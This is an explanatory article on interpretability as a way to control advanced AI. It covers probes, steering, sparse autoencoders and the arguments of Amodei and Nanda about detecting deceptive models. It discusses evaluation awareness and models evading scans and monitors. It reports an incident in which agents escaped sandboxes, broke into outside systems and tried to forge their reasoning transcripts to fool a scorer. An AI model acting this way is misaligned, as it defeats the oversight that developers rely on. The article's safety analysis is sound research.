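# Arguments for and against interpretability-based control of advanced AI

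## How researchers read and change an AI model from the inside

Interpretability research examines an AI model's internal computation to learn how it produces its outputs. Much of the interest in it comes from safety. If researchers could follow what happens inside a model, they might catch misalignment, the pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, before it did damage. Interpretability-based control uses this knowledge to detect, prevent or correct unwanted behaviour. People disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether this can work on advanced AI and how far to rely on it. Most of the models in question are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT and behind AI agents that write code and operate computers.

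### Why developers do not know how their models work

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. The model converts text into numbers, processes them through a series of layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The weights start out random. During training, a program compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic graders prefer. No one decides what a particular weight should do at any stage.

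*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need to design only a model's architecture, training data and training procedure, and that in almost every case they do not understand the mechanisms that result. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses his colleague Chris Olah's phrase that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and contrasts them with ordinary software. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, that is because somebody programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another.

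A developer can print out every weight in a model and still not understand how it works. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small model that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add and carry, but the model used a method based on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, and they could not have done so from the model's answers alone.

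### Activations, features and superposition

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its activations change with each input. Activations are the lists of numbers a model computes internally while processing an input. When a large model processes the word "bridge", each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for it. Researchers often call one position in such a list a neuron.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a model into parts and explain how they interact. Neurons seemed the obvious parts to study, and this approach partly worked in image-recognition models. Amodei recalls a car-detecting neuron that took input from wheel-detecting neurons and responded to wheels beneath the car. But most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory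 of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

Researchers look for features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature is usually a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons. The standard example comes from early language systems, which assigned each word a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender.

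The term "feature" is loosely defined. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively prefer to define a feature as a property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. Any claim to have found "the deception feature" is therefore somewhat imprecise too.

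The same paper offers superposition, in which a network stores more features (concepts) than its activations have dimensions (numbers), as an explanation for the jumbled neurons. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be *nearly* perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two numbers. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

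Features stored in superposition interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This does little harm as long as the features seldom occur together and the network can filter out the small false readings. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over from toy networks to real ones. If it does, it could make safety monitoring harder. Rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, and the concepts that a safety monitor most needs to isolate may well be rare.

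### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

The usual tool for untangling superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, setting every negative value to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up one direction d for each feature, multiplied by that feature's strength, plus a constant b:

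x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt list plus a penalty that grows with the feature strengths. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, so a few active features have to account for each activation.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their largest autoencoder had room for about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token. One feature responded to the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python code. It also responded to the same misspelling in two other programming languages and to division by zero, but not to "rihgt" in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the feature to a high value while the model read code with no bug, the model produced an error message,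 which is evidence that the feature also affects what the model writes.

Such a catalogue is incomplete. Amodei writes of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million. The autoencoders captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an outside assessment, says that just under half of the units seem interpretable, and notes the complication that Claude itself did the interpreting. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

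Features also affect one another, and a group of features that does so in a series of steps is called a circuit. Amodei gives the example of the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". When he wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected there to be millions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that doesn't need a catalogue of features. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models that turns activations into a text description and then turns the description back into activations.

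### A probe and a steering vector, worked through

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property, such as deception, from a model's activations. The researcher chooses the property in advance, whereas an autoencoder finds features without anyone specifying them. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects activations from many honest and many deceptive answers, then fits a weight to each number in the activations so that the deceptive answers score high.

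Suppose a model had only three numbers in its list, and that on some answer the activations were h = (2, −1, 3). Suppose the probe's weights were w = (0.5, 0, 1), with a constant (the bias) of −3. Multiply each activation by its weight, add up, and add the bias:

score = (0.5 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (1 × 3) − 3 = 1

The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into the probe's estimated probability that the answer is deceptive, here about 0.73.

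Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The third number contributes most to the score, so a researcher might add (0, 0, −2) to the activations, which makes them (2, −1, 1). The score falls to 1 + 0 + 1 − 3 = −1, and the probability falls to about 0.27.

The probe's reading can fall without the model becoming less deceptive, because the weights (0.5, 0, 1) belong to the probe, and the model's later layers multiply the activations by quite different numbers. For example, most of the deceptive examples may have been about money, and the third number may track talk of money. Lowering it would then lower the reading without reducing the deception. The model's behavior can also change without the reading changing. The probe gives the second number no weight, so adding (0, 5, 0) would leave the probability at 0.73 even if the later layers turned that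 change into completely different behavior. Researchers have to run the altered model and check what it does to find out whether it has become less deceptive.

Probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, which Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems. Templeton and colleagues built simple probe directions from a handful of examples and pushed activations along them. In most cases the behaviour did not change as expected, even where steering with an autoencoder feature had worked, though they cautioned that the result might not hold for probes in general. They also warned against reading too much into the features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. For example, a model summarising a spy novel can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

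The most famous example of steering dates from May 2024. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic then put a version with the feature turned up online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll if a user asked how to spend $10, and would answer a request for a love story with a tale about a car longing to cross the bridge. Anthropic had changed the model's activations without retraining it or adding an instruction to the prompt, and switching off the change would restore the ordinary Claude. The demonstration is very strong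 evidence that the feature influences behaviour, but weaker evidence of fine control, because the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations.

### Detecting, steering and training are different uses

Arguments about interpretability often run together three things that developers can do with a model's internals.

Researchers can read a model's internal activations to detect problems without changing the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) uses probes in this way to look for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools.) A bad probe misses problems or raises false alarms, but it doesn't change how the model behaves.

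Changing a model's internals while it runs is a bigger step than reading them. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe how Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested, and the researchers wanted to see how the model would act without that recognition. A mistake in this kind of steering can change behaviour in ways nobody wanted, but the weights stay the same and the effect ends when the steering stops.

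Developers can also use the internals as a training signal, for instance by lowering a model's reward whenever a deception probe scores high. This changes the weights and can make the probe less reliable. In the three-number example, training could lower the score by removing the deception or by moving whatever represents it into the second number, where the probe has no weight. Nothing built into the training program favors removing the deception. So a good argument against training on a probe may not apply to reading one, and a probe that detects deception well may still be useless for steering.

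### Black-box methods and the written chain of thought

Detection, steering and training on internals are white-box methods, which use a model's internals. Black-box methods use only what a model reads, writes and does. The simplest is to ask the model about its aims, which Amodei compares to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. Testers can also put the model in staged situations and watch what it does, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts.

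Reading a model's chain of thought is a black-box method, because the chain of thought is text that the model produces and reading it requires no access to activations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) nevertheless calls it the model's "internal reasoning", and describes reading it as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. One reason the text is informative is that a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, has a fixed number of layers and can take only so many steps in succession before it produces the next token. For a longer calculation, it needs somewhere to keep intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the written text. The argument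 doesn't cover short reasoning, and the paper calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

Most monitoring in practice is black-box. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that it typically consists of one AI model reviewing another's actions and reasoning text, and that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. They base this on two proxies they call imperfect: how well models reason without writing anything down, and how far they can control what they write. Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's recent model Claude Mythos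 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words, and considers this a reason to speed up work on white-box monitoring. These changes make white-box methods more necessary, but they don't show that the methods work well enough.

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what to do with it. One dispute is about how ambitious interpretability research should be. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind, as Nanda and colleagues describe, and at Anthropic have both turned from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards nearer-term uses, and it is unclear how much safety a partial understanding can provide. Other disputes are more empirical, such as how often the tools detect a model that hides its aims, and whether altering activations changes its behaviour without damaging something else. People also disagree about whether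 developers should ever train on what the tools detect, since this might produce a model the tools can no longer read, and about what someone with bad intentions could do with the same methods. Finally, if interpretability keeps improving but still lags behind the models, they disagree about whether that is a reason to keep building more capable AI, to pace the work so that safety research can keep up, or to pause it.

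## The case for making interpretability the main means of control

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei's April 2025 essay, comes closest to a public case for giving interpretability the leading role. Amodei gives it the unusually important job of checking independently whether other methods have worked. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI systems work. He doesn't claim that interpretability would be enough on its own. A footnote mentions other techniques for reducing risk, and Anthropic's earlier strategy statement, *Core Views on AI Safety*, lists mechanistic interpretability as one of several promising research directions.

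### Amodei's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many of the risks of AI come from opacity, or would be much easier to deal with if people could see how models work.
2. Nobody can clear a model of deception by questioning it, because a deceptive model would give reassuring answers.
3. A model's internals could provide evidence that its behaviour cannot.
4. Overwhelmingly powerful AI may be only a few years away, and the economy and national security will depend on it.

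So interpretability has to mature before such AI arrives.

The first premise applies to several problems. Developers can't predict what a model will do in every situation, so they struggle to rule out misalignment. They also struggle to prevent misuse, because there are so many possible jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and a developer only learns about one when somebody finds it. Amodei suggests that looking inside a model might allow developers to block jailbreaks systematically and to establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. He also mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, and the question of whether AI systems are sentient. Their own reports are poor evidence of sentience, because training might teach a model to seem fine when it isn't. Misuse fits the premise least well. Amodei concedes that anyone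 who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a developer can't prevent this by understanding the model better.

The second premise looks stronger now than it did in April 2025. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed evaluation awareness during some of Anthropic's pre-release tests, and that a test model became more misaligned when researchers steered it to believe that nobody was evaluating it. A model may therefore do well on a behavioural test only because it knows it is being tested. In this case, though, the researchers used interpretability to improve a behavioural test, not to replace it.

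To support the third premise, Amodei compares a model to a clockwork watch. The watch may tick normally today, but someone who opened it could see that it will probably break down next month. He argues that a person who understood a model's workings could, in principle, work out what it would do in situations nobody can stage, and could tell whether it believed what it was saying.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) gives another reason to expect a model's internals to be revealing. Training gives a model feedback on its answers but not on how it represents its thoughts, so even a model whose answers are perfectly deceptive may be unable to hide the deception from a scanner. Nanda says that if aliens were reading his mind, he wouldn't know how to think deceptive thoughts that their tools would miss. Others in his discussion group had the opposite intuition,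 that a model that expected a scan might learn to follow ready-made plans by habit, without having a deceptive thought at the time.

Amodei also hoped that studying models' internals would settle the argument over whether AI systems might deceive people or seek power. When he wrote, he thought nobody had solid evidence of either from a realistic setting. There were only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others "laughably unconvincing", and he sympathised with both reactions. Since then, Lindsey notes, Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Those are outward actions, so more of the evidence has come from behaviour than Amodei expected. Investigators now use interpretability to work out what the models were "thinking" when they acted, which is a narrower role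 than supplying the first proof.

### The "MRI for AI"

The essay compares using this evidence to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, prescribes a drug, then scans again to see whether the drug is working. Amodei wants an "MRI for AI" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. If it found a tendency to lie, the developer would try to correct it with ordinary training methods, such as rewarding honest answers more consistently, and then scan the model again. He expected such formal tests to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models.

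The second scan is only informative if the treatment hasn't taught the model to pass it. Amodei therefore wants interpretability to be the test set for alignment, with the usual training methods as the training set. In machine learning, a test set is a set of questions that researchers keep out of a model's training and use to judge it, since the model may have memorised the answers to the questions it trained on. By the same reasoning, developers should be very hesitant to train a production model directly on what the scan detects. They should also avoid consulting the scan too often while deciding how to change the training, because each consultation leaks a little information about what it detects.

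The medical analogy is somewhat misleading. A tumour doesn't change in response to the doctor's choice of scanner, so a doctor can scan as often as the treatment requires. When a developer repeatedly scans and retrains a model, each clean result is weaker evidence than the last.

### The timetable

Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's nearer and less demanding goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By this he meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for days or weeks.

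His main proposal for gaining time was export controls on advanced chips. He had long supported them to keep democracies ahead of China, and thought that effective controls could produce a lead of one or two years. The leading countries could then use part of that lead to improve interpretability before they built the most powerful systems. Without the controls, he expected that the United States and China would reach powerful AI at the same time, and that competition between them would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

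These numbers don't fit together well. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and the MRI in 2030, the gap would be three years, which is longer than the entire hoped-for lead. If the MRI took until 2035, the gap would be eight years. The plan works if powerful AI comes later than Amodei feared, if the MRI comes sooner than he would bet on, or if a much cruder scanner is good enough. He relies mostly on the last possibility. He says that the race isn't all-or-nothing and that every advance improves the odds, and he points out that a year earlier researchers couldn't trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside one. This is a good reason to fund the research but a weaker reason to expect it to be ready in time.

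It's also uncertain whether anyone would use the lead to slow down. Amodei was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would do so to address risk, given how much money AI could make. He thought it would be just barely possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. Interpretability therefore needs the time a slowdown would provide, while the slowdown depends on evidence from interpretability. An early, crude tool might produce enough evidence to give researchers time to build a better one, so a good deal depends on what crude tools can find.

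### Disclosure instead of mandatory scans

Despite these views, Amodei opposed a law requiring every powerful model to pass an interpretability scan, at least for the time being, because the techniques were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require of companies. He preferred to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from each other, and outsiders could see which of them were behaving more responsibly.

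By January 2026, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws of this general kind, had passed with Anthropic's support. Amodei gave another reason not to go further too early. Overly prescriptive laws might impose tests that waste time without improving safety, which he calls "safety theater", and the resulting backlash would make safety legislation look silly. He would support stronger rules if stronger evidence of danger emerged.

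The argument against mandatory scans is convincing as long as no scan has a known error rate. A legal requirement to pass a bad test could be worse than no requirement, because it would give unsafe models an official certificate. A company can comply with a disclosure requirement, though, by truthfully reporting that it does very little. Amodei says in the same essay that he is most worried about society-wide rules and the behaviour of the least responsible companies, and disclosure probably has the least effect on companies that don't mind looking irresponsible.

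### What became of Anthropic's goals

Anthropic's later commitments on interpretability were more modest than the 2027 goal. In February 2026 its safety roadmap, a public list of dated targets, included a goal for 1 October 2026 called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", after the document that sets out how Claude should behave. According to *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of old targets, the company aimed to use interpretability in a way that gave "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It had only moderate confidence that it would achieve the interpretability parts of the goal, compared with high confidence for the other parts, partly because there might not be enough time to apply the techniques to a new model before its release.

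Getting some signal that behavioural tests miss is a much lower standard than reliably detecting most problems. Anthropic retired even this goal on 19 October 2026. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its alignment assessments and that all recent system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, included evidence from it. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It didn't say whether interpretability had met the standard of adding meaningful signal. Anthropic's public roadmap (2026) now has no dated goal specifically about interpretability. It still lists systematic alignment audits among the things the company expects to be doing consistently by the time AI can automate large research teams, which it thinks could be as soon as early 2027.

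Most of the retired goal concerned things other than interpretability, such as reviewing training data, and Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals are most effective, so the retirement should not be read as an admission that interpretability failed. But little here suggests that the 2027 goal is close. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei acknowledges researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, and that full understanding is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team.

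### How much understanding is enough

Whether a tiny fraction is a problem depends on the task. The 19 theories of impact that Nanda collected in 2022, when he was at Anthropic, require very different amounts of understanding. Some are about research. Interpretability could show why a model gives misaligned answers, which would help people working on other safety methods, or reveal general principles that help predict future models. Others are about institutions. For instance, rival developers could inspect each other's systems, which would give them more reason to trust one another. The oddest is "microscope AI", in which people train a system to do a complex task, study how it does it, and then do the task themselves without deploying the system.

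Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the theories. Helping other alignment research came first, checking a trained model for deception second, and fully auditing a trained model third, though the full audit was the most controversial of the highly rated ideas. Better regulation and cooperation between developers came last. Nanda warns against taking these off-the-cuff ratings seriously, and they are too old to show what researchers think today.

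The difference between the second and third ideas matters most for Amodei's argument. Nanda calls checking for deception a "much lower bar" than a full audit, since researchers might manage it by examining random parts of a model and recognising something suspicious, without understanding the rest. Finding deception in one part shows that something is wrong, but if researchers find none, they have learned little about the parts they don't understand.

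Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive, and a scan flags 90% of the deceptive models and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 90 deceptive models and 45 honest ones, so two-thirds of the flagged models are deceptive, which is a strong reason to investigate them. It passes 10 deceptive models and 855 honest ones, so about 1.2% of the models that pass are deceptive. That is much lower than the original 10%, but it might still be far too high for a system that controls much of the economy.

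The 90% figure would also be hard to establish. Doctors can check a scan against what a surgeon later finds. AI researchers can plant deception in a model and see whether the scan detects it, but deception that emerged by itself during training might look different.

So a useful signal is enough for some of what Amodei wants, including catching a particular model misbehaving, investigating an incident, and perhaps convincing sceptics that the danger is real. Other goals in his essay require something close to complete understanding. Blocking *all* jailbreaks does, because a single overlooked jailbreak is a way in. So does deducing what a model would do in a situation nobody can test, because its behaviour might depend on a mechanism that researchers haven't found. Using interpretability as the *main* means of control mostly means relying on it to clear models for use, which is where a partial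 tool is weakest.

### Is complete understanding attainable?

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, argues that interpretability researchers can make much more progress. Unlike biologists, they can measure everything in the system they study and repeat any experiment as often as their budget allows. Models also seem to contain orderly structure. Goodfire's researchers recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, and others have found that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. The methods can use more computing power as it becomes available, and AI agents can take over the tedious work of labelling what the tools find. The field is also young and small, and Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on it full-time.

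Researchers do have access to every weight, but they always have, and superposition was still a serious obstacle. The examples of orderly structure are encouraging, but they come from the places where researchers succeeded, and the rest of a model may be less tidy. The small size of the field is probably the best of these reasons, because it makes the slow progress so far only weak evidence of a limit. Ho himself says that success isn't guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

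Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this optimism. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* described talks between Goodfire and OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership. Anthropic has a commercial interest too. Amodei wrote that it would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that pay a premium for explanations. The arguments may still be right, but neither company is a neutral judge of them.

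### From detecting a problem to correcting it

In Amodei's analogy, an MRI finds the disease and a drug treats it, and the scan can be accurate even when no drug works. Goodfire is more ambitious, and wants tools that trace a fault to its cause and then remove it with "surgical edits". Ho's example is the April 2025 ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter its users excessively. Before the release, OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt "off". Ho suggests that better tools might have let the company link that vague impression to a specific change inside the model and trace what had caused it. This is plausible but hypothetical, and knowing the cause of a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it without damaging something else.

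A developer can also act on a scan that shows misalignment without knowing how to fix the model. Nanda describes auditing as a second chance, because a developer who finds misalignment before release can decline to deploy the model. If the tools work early in training, the developer can abandon a bad run before spending much money on it and try a different method. Detecting misalignment is enough for this, as long as some of the attempts turn out well.

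Treatment and retrying have the same weakness, because in both cases the developer stops when the scan comes back clean. Suppose a developer treats 100 deceptive models. The treatment removes the deception in 60 of them, leaves it where the scan can detect it in 30, and changes it into a form that the scan misses in 10. Seventy models pass the second scan, and one in seven of those is still deceptive. If the developer keeps treating the failures, with the same odds each time, until every model passes, about 14 of the original 100 end up deceptive with a clean scan. More rounds of the same scan can't find them, so the developer would need a second test that fails in different ways, or a treatment that is less likely to hide the deception.

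## The case for interpretability as one safeguard among several

Many interpretability researchers now hope their tools can serve as that second test, because the tools' errors may differ from those of behavioural tests. They think this would be well worth having, but doubt that any scan could certify a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people) as safe.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, made the best-known case for this view. In May 2025, soon after Amodei published his essay on the urgency of interpretability, Nanda argued in a post that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He had once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He wrote the post to refute the claim that it was the only path, then added a correction when he noticed that Amodei had not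 quite made that claim.

### Why Nanda distrusts the tools

Nanda accepts that a deceptive model would probably find it harder to fake its internal processing than its answers. But he objects that people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a strict standard that they don't apply to interpretability, which has deep problems of its own even when a model isn't trying to hide anything.

One reason to use other safeguards as well is that interpretability tools make errors. Sparse autoencoders miss some of the information in a model, and by late 2025 Nanda's team saw no sign that these gaps would go away. The missing information could matter for safety.

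Researchers also have no ground truth to check the tools against, such as a list of the model's real concepts. Nanda's team had this problem in 2024, when it spent months making autoencoders more accurate. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team couldn't say what a lower error meant, or how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful.

Finally, proving that a model isn't deceptive is very hard, since the deception could be in a part of the model that researchers don't understand. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99%, or 99.99% of the model to rule that out.

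One reader of the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could get around this problem by running only that part and leaving out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Another reader replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A further worry was that the 99.9% might be an enormous collection of small rules of thumb that each made sense alone, but whose combined effect nobody would understand.

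Nanda isn't very confident in his forecast. He thinks current tools are obviously unreliable, but that predicting what a field will never achieve is a "highly questionable endeavour". He is especially unsure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems worked on interpretability, since they could do work that no human team has time for, such as inspecting every feature in an autoencoder.

### Black-box methods and the remaining options

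Nanda thinks black-box methods, which judge a model by its behaviour, are unreliable too. Models can already tell when someone is testing them, and a model with bad aims might obey only while obedience served those aims. But he thinks developers can do much better than simply asking a model questions. They can edit its chain of thought so that the model seems to have already concluded that it isn't in a test, and then watch what it does. They can question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. They can also set honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. For the first very powerful systems, he would probably try reading the chain of thought before trying interpretability.

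Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect either kind of method to reach this for a superintelligence without a breakthrough, so he sees three options. People can decide not to build superintelligence, have less powerful AI systems research better safeguards, or deploy superintelligence with safeguards they know are unreliable and "roll the dice".

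The second option also needs safeguards, because someone has to check that the AIs doing the research aren't sabotaging it. But these systems would be weaker than a superintelligence and probably much easier to monitor, so imperfect tools might be enough. Nanda says that helping with such systems would justify the investment in interpretability even if it contributed nothing to the safety of superintelligence. His case therefore applies mainly to the period before superintelligence, and someone who expects that period to be very short has less reason to accept it.

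### How much a second monitor adds

*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda's description of interpretability as "a layer in a defence-in-depth strategy". Defence in depth means using several imperfect safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Nanda adds the condition that interpretability's signal has to be "de-correlated" from those of the other safeguards.

Suppose monitor A reads a model's chain of thought and monitor B reads its activations, and that each misses 10% of the cases in which the model misbehaves. The share that gets past both is:

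P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If monitors A and B each miss 10% of cases and their errors are independent, B misses 10% of the cases that A missed, so 1% of all cases get past both (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). If they miss exactly the same cases, 10% get through, the same as with A alone. If B misses half of the cases that A missed, 5% get through.

A poor monitor can therefore be more useful than a good one when added to A. If A misses 10% of cases, adding a monitor that misses 60% independently of A lowers the combined miss rate to 6%, while adding one that misses only the same 10% as A leaves it at 10%. This is why Nanda can think interpretability misses a lot and still want to use it.

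The same arithmetic shows why he doesn't expect defence in depth to be enough for a superintelligence. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of cases would together miss only 0.1%. But if in 2% of cases the model hides its behaviour well enough to fool any monitor its developers can build, at least 2% will get through however many monitors they add. A more capable model could presumably hide its behaviour this well more often.

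Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If each of two monitors wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent, together they flag 1.99%. Over a million harmless actions, that is 19,900 false alarms, compared with 10,000 for one monitor. A developer could investigate only the actions that both monitors flag, but would miss more misbehaviour than with either monitor alone.

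### Whether the errors really differ

Training gives a model feedback on its answers and not on its internals, which is a good reason to expect white-box and black-box methods to make different errors. The difference may be largest in commercial models, which companies train heavily to sound like friendly assistants. Researchers who plant a hidden aim in a test model don't usually train its answers as thoroughly, so their experiments may overstate how well black-box methods would work on a commercial model. Nanda agreed in principle when a reader made this point about his post.

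An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that models can interfere with black-box evidence. Henry describes how AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had researched how to forge, edit or delete these transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents had succeeded in some places, though only on a small scale.

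A monitor that read activations wouldn't have depended on those transcripts. But OpenAI says its existing chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running. And as far as Henry could tell from the reports, nobody read the model's internals during the incident or afterwards. So the case shows that agents may tamper with the transcripts a monitor reads, but not that an activation monitor would have caught them.

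Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text, provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. A monitor that read only the output could easily have missed these cases. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

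This tool could also make some of the same mistakes as a black-box monitor. Both of its halves start as copies of the model under study, and training rewards them for rebuilding the activations rather than for describing them truthfully. The half that writes the description might pick up the topic of a conversation and guess what a model would probably be thinking then. Its description could sound insightful but contain little that a careful reader of the transcript couldn't have guessed. Other white-box tools can have a similar problem. If researchers train a probe on examples labelled by a transcript-reading model, the probe may learn to repeat that model's mistakes.

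Developers most need to know how often the white-box monitor catches what the black-box monitor misses, and finding out requires testing both on a large set of known misbehaviour. A few striking cases show that this happens, but not whether adding the white-box monitor cuts the misses by a tenth or by nine-tenths. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. Until somebody measures how much the monitors' misses overlap, developers shouldn't multiply the two miss rates and present the result as the risk.

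### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025 Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It had also made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after finding them useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model but worse than simpler tools at detecting or changing a concept researchers had already identified. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't call for everyone to stop pursuing it, but argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good working on something else.

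Part of the reason was disappointment with the progress that the team and others had made. Most existing techniques struggled with large models that reason at length and act in complicated environments, which are the ones that matter most for safety. Even a basic experiment could mislead. To find out what a component does, researchers often disable it and see what changes, but other parts of the model may compensate, so an important component can look unimportant. (Researchers call this self-repair.)

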